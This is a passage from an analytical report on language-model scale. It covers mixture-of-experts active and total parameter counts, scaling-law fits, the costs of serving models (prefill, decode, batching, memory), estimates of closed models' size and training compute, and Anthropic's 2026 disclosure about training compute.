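Older results are similarly mixed. 钛媒体's *从数参数到算算力*, which the Chinese technology outlet labels as AI-generated, cites scores from the Switch Transformer paper by Fedus and colleagues. With the same arithmetic per token, the sparse Switch-Base scored 6.2 points higher than the dense T5-Base on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, but lower on the harder set of ARC science questions, with 32.8 against T5-Base's 35.5. The article concludes that more parameters help a model remember more without thinking more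 deeply. However, Switch-Base also scored 6.7 points higher on Winogrande, a test of identifying what a word in a sentence refers to, which depends far more on common sense than on stored facts.

DeepSeek's two V4 models fit the popular view better, since V4-Pro's lead over V4-Flash was large in factual recall and negligible in reasoning. But V4-Pro also has 3.8 times as many active parameters, and those did not help much with reasoning either, so the reasoning test may have been too easy to separate the models.

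A sparse model can also make up for its low computation per token by writing more tokens. Abnar and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, using dense Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and one MoE model from the same family. They varied the length of the answers by showing the models worked examples of different lengths. Accuracy rose with length in every model, and rose faster in the MoE model than in dense models with the same number of active parameters. They took this as a sign that MoE models benefit more from extra computation when answering. But larger dense models also gained more from longer answers, so a simpler explanation may be that the inactive parameters made the MoE model more capable, and it therefore behaved like a larger dense model.

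### Tang Jie's argument

Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), brought the distinction between recall and reasoning to a wide audience with a post on X on 19 August 2026. According to 张 in *智谱创始人唐杰聊Scaling Law*, Tang argued that total parameters determine how much knowledge a model can store, including rare facts, while its capacity for long chains of reasoning depends on its active parameters and the effective depth of its computation. He gave the example of finding a software flaw, which may take 20 linked steps that a model cannot follow just by having memorised many known flaws.

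People often reduce Tang's argument to the slogan that parameters are knowledge and FLOPs are intelligence. The slogan is cruder than what he wrote, and the 钛媒体 article in which it appears does not clearly attribute it to him. *Death of Params*, from the English-language newsletter Latent Space, quotes his post and presents him as saying that a parameter count means little unless one also knows the amount of data, how the developer spends its compute and who will run the model. Tang was also discussing models that already have enough parameters to hold the knowledge they need.

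Tang cited a 2025 study by Roberts and colleagues, which found that the best number of training tokens per parameter depends on the task, with memorisation favouring more parameters and reasoning favouring more data. When they held that ratio fixed, adding total parameters made reasoning worse, while activating more experts steadily improved it. This is the most direct support for his view, and it goes further than the finding by Jelassi and colleagues that reasoning levelled off.

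Tang's example is much weaker evidence. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, with 753 billion total parameters and 40 billion active ones. After another month of reinforcement learning on long tasks, its score on Artificial Analysis's index of AI ability rose from 53 to 60. Tang called this a controlled experiment, and it shows that post-training can add a lot without a larger model. But both parameter counts stayed the same, so the comparison cannot show what either contributes. The result also fits the slogan badly, because the model improved with no change in the arithmetic it performs per token. Tang had a reason to play down model size, because critics had asked why Zhipu had not trained a new base model. He said, though, that a larger base model and more pretraining data remained options.

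The moderate version of his claim is probably right. Total parameters are the better guide to how many facts a model knows, and active parameters matter more for reasoning than for recall. The stronger claim, that inactive parameters do nothing for reasoning, is harder to support because they reduce pretraining loss, and lower loss usually goes with better performance on many kinds of tasks.

### Which parameter count best predicts the loss?

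Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) make the most direct comparison of active and total parameter counts in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*. They trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters, all on the same number of tokens, and then tested how well different formulas accounted for the loss, using R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The expert ratio in the table is the number of experts divided by the number chosen for each token.

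| Quantities in the formula | R² |
|---|---|
| Active parameters | 0.641 |
| Total parameters | 0.926 |
| Active parameters and expert ratio | 0.944 |
| Total parameters and expert ratio | 0.983 |
| Total parameters, active parameters and their interaction | 0.988 |

Total parameters are clearly the better single predictor, and adding a measure of sparsity improves the prediction further. The last formula has the highest R², but its inputs overlap so much that the estimates of their separate effects are unreliable. R² also depends on how widely each parameter count varied among the models, so it does not measure how much an inactive parameter adds to a model's ability.

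The fitted exponents give a better idea of that:

L ∝ total⁻⁰·⁰⁵² × (expert ratio)⁰·⁰¹⁸ × (number of experts)⁰·⁰⁰⁵.

If the expert ratio is close to the sparsity factor and the small last term is ignored, the formula becomes L ∝ total⁻⁰·⁰³⁴ × active⁻⁰·⁰¹⁸. This gives total parameters about two thirds of the weight and active parameters one third, which is within the range from the safety probes. Under this simplified formula, DeepSeek-V3 would match a dense model with 246 billion parameters. The full formula, with V3's actual expert ratio of 32 and its 256 experts, gives only 119 billion. Liew and colleagues fitted the formula to small sparse models, so both figures depend on extrapolating it to dense models and to models of V3's size.

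Loss also depends on design choices that the two parameter counts don't capture. Liew and colleagues found that models with nearly the same active and total parameters differed in loss by about 1% depending on the granularity of their experts. By their formula, lowering the loss by 1% takes about 21% more parameters. A badly chosen ratio of width to depth raised the loss by up to 1.1% in one set of models.

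A blend of active and total parameter counts therefore predicts pretraining loss better than either count alone. A weight of about two thirds on total parameters fits the evidence somewhat better than the geometric mean, though the right weight could easily be 0.15 higher or lower. With a two-thirds weight, the dense equivalents of GPT-4 and Kimi K3 are about 980 billion and 930 billion parameters, too close to say which is larger.

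## What does a sparse model cost to serve?

A sparse model costs about as much to run as a dense model of its active size when it reads a prompt, but a good deal more when it writes an answer quickly, because the chips then have to fetch nearly all of its parameters from memory. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 costs as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters when it reads, and one with about 950 billion when it writes quickly. Total parameters therefore add to the cost of serving, even though they add nothing to training compute. As demand for AI products grew after 2023, developers had a strong reason to keep their models small even as they spent more on training them.

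### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Serving has a reading phase, called prefill, and a writing phase, called decode. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In decode, it produces one token at a time, because each new token depends on the previous one. Decode seldom keeps the chips fully busy with arithmetic, but Epoch AI points out that prefill can if the prompt is long enough.

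The difference comes from memory, because a chip has to fetch a parameter before it can multiply by it. When the model reads a prompt, one fetch serves thousands of tokens, so fetching takes little time compared with the arithmetic. The arithmetic is about two operations per active parameter per token. Reading a 10,000-token prompt therefore takes DeepSeek-V3 about 7.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which one H100 running at its 16-bit peak would complete in less than a second.

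While a model is writing its answer, each fetch of the weights produces only one token per request. Providers therefore process many users' requests in a batch, so that they share each fetch. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) gives measurements for PaLM 540B, a dense Google model, running on 64 Google chips with 128-token prompts and eight-token answers. The last two columns below are calculated from its timings.

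| Requests in the batch | Utilisation when reading | Utilisation when writing | Chip time per written token, relative to a read token | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 1% | 51 | 31 |
| 64 | 48% | 10% | 4.8 | 25 |
| 1,024 | 45% | 37% | 1.2 | 5.8 |

With a large enough batch, writing a token becomes nearly as cheap as reading one, but each user gets the answer at about a fifth of the speed. Providers have to balance cost against speed. List prices reflect the higher cost of writing. *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026) lists both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written.

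### Why the inactive parameters slow down writing

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, sets out the time needed to write one token for every request in a batch. Slightly simplified, it is

time = communication + the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ FLOP/s).

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can fetch per second. The formula takes the larger of the two terms because chips can fetch and calculate at the same time. For a dense model on H100s, the terms are equal at about 300 requests, and with fewer requests the chips wait for memory.

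In a sparse model, the operations depend on the active parameters, but the bytes read depend on how many experts the whole batch needs. If r is the number of experts divided by the number chosen for each token, and the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, a batch of b requests uses a share of the experts equal to

1 − (1 − 1/r)ᵇ.

| Requests in the batch | GPT-4 (2 of 16 experts) | DeepSeek-V3 (8 of 256 routed experts) |
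|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 3% |
| 10 | 74% | 27% |
| 100 | 100% | 96% |

When one person runs DeepSeek-V3 on their own machine, the machine reads only a small part of the model's parameters for each token. A busy provider's servers read almost all of them at every step but do little computation with each expert's parameters. With 100 simultaneous requests, each expert in V3 processes about three tokens per step on average.

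The balance point therefore rises by roughly the sparsity factor, from 300 requests to about 2,000 for GPT-4 and 5,500 for DeepSeek-V3. Most fast services run far below that. *LatentMoE* (2026) also concludes that memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic limits the experts in Qwen3-235B-A22B at the small batch sizes that quick responses require.

Communication between chips makes large batches even harder to use. To generate tokens faster, a provider spreads the model over more chips, which split the memory reads but have to exchange results in every layer, and the amount of data they exchange grows with the batch. In an article for Epoch AI, Erdil calculated that Llama 3.3 70B, running on eight H100s with 300 requests, would take 2.7 milliseconds per token to exchange data for the feed-forward blocks alone, on top of about 5 milliseconds of arithmetic. One commercial provider was already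 serving the model at about 5 milliseconds per token in total, so it must have been using much smaller batches, where memory reads matter more.

Neither the active nor the total parameter count captures the cost of long contexts. For every token it writes, a model must also read its stored record of the request's earlier tokens, and requests cannot share these records as they share parameters. The design of the attention layers also affects how quickly a model processes a prompt. Epoch AI measured how long models took to begin answering. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an extra 10,000 prompt tokens added 0.14 seconds at a context of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds at a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds at both lengths.

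### GPT-4 as a dense model

In an article for Epoch AI, Erdil estimates what size of dense model would match GPT-4 on each factor that can slow inference. He uses the leaked figures and assumes that a dense model's depth and width grow with the cube root of its size.

| Possible bottleneck | Equivalent dense model |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion |
| Memory reads | 1,800 billion |
| Number of layers | 400 billion |
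| Data moved between chips | 635 billion |

The number of layers matters because each one adds a delay while the chips exchange results. GPT-4 reportedly has 120 layers, close to the 126 in Llama 3.1 405B. The last row uses Erdil's calculation that GPT-4 moves half as much data as a dense model of the same total size and depth. Under the cube-root assumption, the data moved grows with size to the power ⅔, so halving it corresponds to a model 2.8 times smaller.

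For reading prompts, only arithmetic matters, and GPT-4 behaves like a dense model with 275 billion parameters. The same holds for slow writing in very large batches. For fast writing with short contexts, arithmetic drops out. Erdil gave memory reads half of the weight and split the other half between the two communication rows:

1,800^½ × 400^¼ × 635^¼ ≈ 950 billion.

He also offered a general formula, which multiplies the total parameter count by k^0.63 ÷ E^0.44 for a model that uses k of its E experts. It gives only about 820 billion for GPT-4. The exponents follow from the same weights if a sparse model is as deep as a dense model of its active size, which for GPT-4 is 1,800 × 2/16 = 225 billion parameters. GPT-4 is apparently deeper than that, so the direct calculation is better for this model. The formula also treats each expert as a full-width feed-forward block, so it is unsuitable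 for models with many narrow experts, such as DeepSeek-V3.

The 950 billion estimate depends on a judgement about how to weight memory reads and communication. If memory reads were the only bottleneck, the estimate would be 1.8 trillion parameters, and if communication were, it would be about 500 billion. Still, 950 billion is close to 980 billion, the estimated size of a dense model as capable as GPT-4 when total parameters get a two-thirds weight. By these rough measures, GPT-4's sparsity saved OpenAI little on fast answers compared with that dense model, but made prompts about 3.5 times cheaper to process.

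### Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with dense models

Erdil used his full set of equations to find efficient ways to serve several models on H100s at $2 per chip-hour. The three models below store each parameter in 8 bits. The figures assume speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, so one pass through the large model can yield more than one token.

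| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million written tokens | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 116 | $1.10 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 | 8 |

DeepSeek-V3 has about half as many active parameters as Llama 3 70B but costs four times as much per generated token at a similar speed. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, it is 16% cheaper and nearly twice as fast, but these gains are much smaller than the 11-fold difference in training compute between the two models. The costs are estimates from a model of the hardware, not measurements, and cover only generating tokens. When reading prompts, V3 would keep nearly all of its 11-fold advantage in arithmetic.

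Adhinarayanan and Jayasena (2026), who work at the chipmaker AMD, go further in *The qs Inequality* and argue that sparse models are structurally worse to serve. They describe a double penalty. Routing splits a batch among the experts, so each fetched parameter serves fewer tokens. The idle experts also take up memory that could hold the records of more requests, which makes the batch smaller. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena calculate that a dense model of equal quality could generate 4.5 times as many tokens per second as DeepSeek-V3 on the same hardware, at a context of 128,000 tokens.

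Their test for this disadvantage is qs < 1, where s is the share of experts that each token uses and q is the size of an equally good dense model divided by the sparse model's active parameters. The product qs is, in effect, the dense model's size divided by the sparse model's total size. It is below 1 whenever inactive parameters contribute less to quality than active ones, which is practically always. For DeepSeek-V3, a dense equivalent of 246 billion parameters gives qs = 0.37, so at the same batch size V3 would have to fetch 2.7 times as many bytes as the dense model.

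The inequality holds for services that spend most of their time fetching parameters. It is not enough to identify which sparse models are expensive to serve, because that also depends on the batch size and on how much of the work is processing prompts. V3 needs less than a sixth of the arithmetic of a 246-billion-parameter dense model, and this saving matters more with long prompts or very large batches. Adhinarayanan and Jayasena suggest using sparse models mainly to save on training and then distilling them into dense ones for serving. Most developers of large open models have not done this, as the predominance of sparse releases in 2026 shows.

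### How memory limits total parameters

The chips that serve a model must fit both its parameters and the records of users' requests in memory. *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving* (2026) expresses this as a limit on batch size, since the records grow with the number of requests and the length of their contexts. A larger model on the same chips therefore serves fewer requests at a time.

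The combined memory of a group of chips with fast links between them matters most. In Erdil's figures for the H100, a chip can receive 450 gigabytes per second from others in the same server but only 50 from another server. Traffic between experts could have slowed DeepSeek-V3's training, and it can also make the slower links a bottleneck in serving.

The table shows the largest model that would fit if its parameters took up half of a group's memory. The memory figures for the H200, B200 and B300 servers come from NVIDIA's *Components*, the figure for the GB200 rack from NVIDIA's product page, and the figure for the GB300 rack from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

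| Linked group | Memory (terabytes) | Total parameters at 8 bits | Total parameters at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 | 0.3 trillion | 0.6 trillion |
| 8 H200s | 1.1 | 0.6 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| 8 B200s | 1.44 | 0.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 8 B300s | 2.3 | 1.2 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| 72 chips, GB200 rack | 13.4 | 6.7 trillion | 13.4 trillion |
| 72 chips, GB300 rack | about 20 | 10 trillion | 20 trillion |

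GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion parameters take up 1.8 terabytes at 8 bits, almost the entire memory of three H100 servers. A much larger successor would have had to be split across many servers if its developer had only eight-chip ones. A 72-chip rack can hold a model about nine times as large as an eight-chip server with the same generation of chips can. Moving to newer eight-chip servers adds less memory. The one that NVIDIA lists for its Rubin chips has 2.3 terabytes, the same as a B300 server, although it can read that memory almost three times as fast.

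Erdil thinks that memory capacity rarely limits efficient serving on NVIDIA's chips. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes of memory, so it cannot exceed 41 tokens per second if it must read all of it for each token. A faster service must store less on each chip, so it needs more chips than it would just to hold the model. His efficient setup for GPT-4 uses 100 H100s, which have 8 terabytes of memory in total. Speculative decoding weakens the argument, since a pass that yields three tokens would raise the limit to about 120 tokens per second, and many services are slower than that.

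His own results also suggest that spreading a model across several servers is expensive. Llama 3 70B fits in one H100 server at either 16 or 8 bits, and moving to 8 bits roughly halves its cost, from $0.51 to $0.27 per million tokens. Llama 3.1 405B fits in one server only at 8 bits. Moving it from 16 to 8 bits cuts its cost from $7.33 to $1.31 at a similar speed, and the number of chips from 23 to 8. Halving the bytes would explain a twofold saving, and staying within one server probably explains much of the rest.

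The memory limit on total parameters is therefore soft. Providers can spread a model over many servers, as Erdil's setup for DeepSeek-V3 does with 54 chips, but this makes serving slower or more expensive. Memory does not limit active parameters in the same way, because they are only a part of the total.

### Estimating a closed model's size from its price and speed

If larger models are slower and more expensive to serve, a model's speed and price give some indication of its size. Erdil used this in December 2024 to estimate two models whose developers had not disclosed their parameter counts. He started from these figures for short requests:

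| Model | Tokens per second for each user | Price per million written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 100 to 150 | $10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 |

Erdil then calculated how fast and how cheaply a provider could run GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller versions of it, on H200 chips at $3 an hour. For OpenAI to serve GPT-4o comfortably at more than 100 tokens per second and still make money at $10, the model had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or around 200 billion total parameters. He wrote that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, giving a range of 100 to 400 billion.

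A simpler rule gives a range that overlaps this one. Erdil (2025) shows that the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of a dense model's size, which agrees well with measurements on three sizes of PaLM. GPT-4o was 1.8 to 2.7 times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo, so by this rule it would be 3.3 to 7.4 times smaller than Turbo. If Turbo was as large as GPT-4, GPT-4o would have about 250 to 550 billion parameters. If Turbo was smaller than GPT-4, as its lower price suggests, GPT-4o would be smaller than this estimate.

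The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Erdil thought a highly optimised setup might serve even the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's speed and price without a loss. He concluded that Sonnet was much smaller only because he assumed Anthropic charged well above its costs. His guess of around 400 billion parameters also took into account that Sonnet hardly slowed down with 100,000 tokens of context. Without the assumed markup, Sonnet could have been several times larger.

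Erdil did not assume a specific markup for OpenAI or Anthropic. At a given price, a higher markup implies a lower serving cost and therefore a smaller model. His 2025 paper found that companies serving open Llama models charged less than twice what they would pay to rent the chips. But those companies compete to sell the same models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were each the only developer of theirs.

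Undisclosed engineering can distort estimates of a model's size as much as the markup can. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost per token. An outsider who applied the square-root rule without knowing about the speculative decoding would estimate the model at a quarter of its real size. Storing parameters in fewer bits or using newer chips has a similar effect.

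In his article for Epoch AI, Erdil explains why he estimated total parameters from speed, even though active parameters determine the arithmetic. He argues that providers generate fast responses in small batches, where memory reads and communication limit speed, so speed is a better indicator of total parameters than of active ones. But models with different sparsity can run at the same speed. Erdil calculated that a sparse model with one eighth of its experts active generates text about as fast as a dense model half its size. The speed that implied 200 billion parameters in a model built like GPT-4 could therefore equally come from a dense model with about 100 billion.

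### Why heavy use favours smaller models

A developer pays for training once but for serving with every request. Counting only arithmetic, the operations over a model's lifetime are

6ND + 2NT,

where N is the active parameter count, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens it reads and writes for users. Serving catches up with training when T reaches 3D. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 47 trillion tokens. In money it happens sooner, because writing uses the chips less efficiently than training does.

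A smaller N lowers both terms, and the developer can make up for some of the lost ability by training on more text. Suppose a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens reaches the same loss as one with 50 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, against 1.2 × 10²⁴ for the larger, but it uses 10¹¹ fewer operations for every token it serves. The two models' total compute, including training, is equal once each has served 3 trillion tokens, or 3 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each.

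In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) added serving costs to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. They found that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the original law recommends. To test the approach, they trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter. However, scaling laws fitted only at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated the benefit of the extra text.

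Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are dense models of the same size, but Meta trained the first on about 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion. By the 6ND rule, training compute rose from 8.4 × 10²³ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over sevenfold, while the arithmetic needed to serve each token did not increase. At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute used for Llama 3 70B would have trained a model with about 230 billion parameters, which would need more than three times as much arithmetic per token served. Erdil cites this pair to show that training compute can grow without a larger model, so a constant or falling parameter count is weak evidence that pretraining has stopped growing.

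Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the developer can offer most users only the small model. The small model can learn from text that the large one generates and also directly from the probabilities that the large one assigns to each possible next token. Erdil believed that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet this way, although he had no direct evidence. If he was right, the models on sale in 2024 were smaller than the largest ones their developers had trained.

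Reasoning models strengthened the preference for small models, because they write many tokens that the user never sees. If a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer, the user pays for eleven and waits for all of them. Better hardware weakens this preference, because it makes a model of any given size cheaper to serve. Erdil estimated that even the chips of 2024 could have served a model 50 times the size of GPT-4, at 10 to 20 tokens per second and about $3,000 per million output tokens. He thought that at that price most customers would do better with a smaller model that reasons for longer.

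## How reliable are outside estimates of closed models' scale?

Outside estimates of a closed model's training compute are usually accurate to within a factor of two or three if the developer has revealed its hardware or costs, but they can be off by a factor of five if they rest on test scores alone. Estimates also tend to be too high for efficient developers, because a model that scores well looks like one that took a lot of compute to train. The best check so far came in December 2026, when Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year took under 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outsiders had typically overestimated the figure. Outsiders can still only guess at these models' parameter counts.

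### How Epoch AI fills the gaps

Epoch AI graded its confidence in each entry on its mid-2025 list of 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. It rated nine "high-precision", 14 "low-precision" and ten "speculative". The high-precision entries come from developers such as Meta, NVIDIA and xAI, which disclosed enough about their models or hardware for a direct calculation. None of the nine is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure, only an argument that the model must be over the threshold given its abilities and its developer's resources. The grades are rough, since GPT-4 is low-precision on this list but falls in the least certain category of Epoch's general guide.

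When a developer reveals too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI often imputes the compute, which means inferring it from benchmark scores:

1. It collects scores on tests such as MMLU and GPQA, both for models whose compute it knows and for those it wants to estimate.
2. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute. It uses only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, since the closed models were probably no worse.
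3. It reads the closed model's compute off each curve and takes the median.

This gives an estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model of early 2024, and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed a few months later. The estimate for GPT-4o is 3.8 × 10²⁵. According to the entry for Opus, its compute was known to be similar to GPT-4's, which is consistent with the Opus estimate.

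To test the method, Epoch AI hid the compute of models it did know and tried to recover it.

| Model left out | Actual compute | Imputed compute | Imputed ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Leaving out all three Llama 3 models at once gave ratios of 0.5, 3.2 and 1.2. Across the seven results, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. With an average error, Claude 3 Opus's training compute could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. With an error of a factor of five, it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 8 × 10²⁵.

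The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, the only sparse model in the test. One case proves little, but an error in this direction is to be expected, because sparse models get better scores from the same compute than the dense models that dominate the curves. The test also stops at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so it doesn't measure the method's accuracy for larger runs.

The S-shaped curves also flatten near the top, so small differences in score there imply large differences in compute. On a standard logistic curve, one extra point at a score of 95% changes the logarithm of the compute estimate about five times as much as one extra point at 50%. Older tests therefore become useless for imputing compute as models approach full marks.

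### Why imputed compute cannot measure efficiency

Imputing a model's training compute from its benchmark score assumes that a given score takes a given amount of compute. Using the imputed figure to judge how efficiently the developer used its compute is therefore circular, because the figure already assumes a level of efficiency.

Suppose the curve for some test puts a score of 80% at 4 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer finds better methods and reaches 80% with only 10²⁵, a compute multiplier of 4. Imputing the model's compute from the curve gives 4 × 10²⁵. Dividing the curve's figure by the imputed one then gives a multiplier of 1, which hides the improvement in efficiency. If the developer's previous model also took 10²⁵ operations, the developer's training compute appears to have quadrupled even though it stayed the same.

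More generally, if the score depends on m × C, where C is the training compute and m is the compute multiplier relative to the reference models, then using the curve to estimate compute from the score gives m × C, or effective compute. Effective compute is a reasonable measure of how good a model is, but people mainly want to know whether models improved in the years after GPT-4 because C grew or because m did, and effective compute can't be used to tell these apart.

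Epoch AI declined to impute a training compute figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model was newer than the others, so algorithmic progress would have made its compute look too large. Algorithms were also improving before Gemini 2.0 Pro, so a milder version of the same bias probably affects the estimates Epoch did make. Epoch also left out reasoning models such as o1, whose scores may relate differently to training compute.

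The two Claude figures show that the method is a poor guide to growth. They suggest that Anthropic's training compute rose 2.3-fold from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each figure is off by the average factor of 2.2, in opposite directions, the true change could be either a halving or an 11-fold increase. Some errors would be common to both models and cancel out, but an error caused by a gain in efficiency between the two would not.

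Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars allows a rough check of the imputed figure. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, $20 million to $50 million buys 1.4 to 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the imputed figure is at the very top of the range. Epoch AI also quotes Amodei as saying that no larger or more expensive model was involved in the training, which contradicts Erdil's plausible guess that Anthropic had distilled Sonnet from a larger model.

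### What Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models, and on 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same disclosure on X, saying that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models and that many took far less than 10²⁶ operations (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) describes Kaplan as repeating McCandlish's disclosure, so the two statements count as one piece of evidence.

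The 10²⁶ limit probably covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, though the evidence is second-hand. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish clarified this on X. Pretraining compute was under 10²⁶ either way, and lower still if the total includes reinforcement learning. The difference matters more to people who regulate by total compute, because if the limit covers only pretraining, reinforcement learning could have pushed some of these models past 10²⁶.

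"Most" allows for exceptions, which may be the models people care about most. Anthropic's late 2026 range runs from Haiku, the smallest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable, and the first three could make up a majority. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, replied to backslashN that the statement is compatible with Fable and the closely related Mythos models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He took it to mean that some other Opus models were below the limit, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0. This reading would explain the phrase about advancing the frontier, since an Opus model could have been the best available before Mythos arrived in April.

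The disclosure therefore doesn't settle whether the best-known guess about Mythos is right. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated that Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations, based on Anthropic's overall supply of compute. But a company's total supply is a weak guide to the size of any single run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that spending, and a run of 10²⁷ costs $1.4 billion. Anthropic could afford either, so an outsider cannot infer from its budget which one it chose.

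California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected that change to affect Anthropic more than most developers and to bring more Claude models under regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, at least some of the Claude models below 10²⁶ must be above 10²⁵. McCandlish attributed their relatively low compute to Anthropic training more efficiently than its rivals, though he acknowledged that he could not see their data. If he is right, curves fitted to other companies' models would overstate the compute of Claude models. The disclosure doesn't directly test Epoch's imputed figures, however, because those were for models from 2024 and early 2025.

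Anthropic has commented directly on one of those earlier models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Mollick, who says Anthropic told him that the model was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI used the cost to estimate training compute, with a central estimate of 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Anthropic also told Mollick that future models would be much bigger. If Epoch's central estimate is right, most of the 2026 Claude models took less than three times as much compute as 3.7 Sonnet, so only the exceptions could be much bigger in compute terms.

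### How Nesov revised his estimate for Claude Opus

Nesov's reply shows that a size estimate needs many assumptions, few of which a disclosure can test. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is at least three times too high if those models are among the ones Anthropic meant. The table gives his earlier and revised assumptions. The training tokens and the revised compute follow from the other values by the 6ND rule.

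| Quantity | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Training hardware, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Utilisation in serving | 60% to 70% | about 40% |

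The number format and the hardware account for the fall in compute. Nesov had assumed 8-bit arithmetic because NVIDIA designed its Rubin chips to run it 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with the usual factor of two. On H100s, switching to 16-bit lowers the estimate from 3 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁶, which is still over Anthropic's limit. Also halving the number of chips lowers it to about 7.5 × 10²⁵. At 40% utilisation, both the original run and the revised one would last a little under three months, so the revised estimate is at least as plausible as the original.

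The other changes affect how the smaller amount of compute is split between parameters and training tokens. If compute is six times active parameters times tokens (C = 6ND) and the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, active parameters grow with the square root of compute. At 120 tokens per parameter, a quarter of the compute would therefore have trained a model half the size, with about 320 billion active parameters.

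Nesov was reluctant to halve his estimate of the model's size because of Anthropic's prices. He had chosen the original size partly to be consistent with the price of Opus, the cost of the chips and his beliefs about Anthropic's profit margin. A model half the size needs half the arithmetic per token, so at the same price Anthropic's margin would be higher than he believed. To bring the margin back down, he would have had to assume that Anthropic's chips run at only about 30% of their peak when serving users. He compromised by assuming fewer tokens per parameter, which keeps the model larger, and a utilisation of perhaps 40%.

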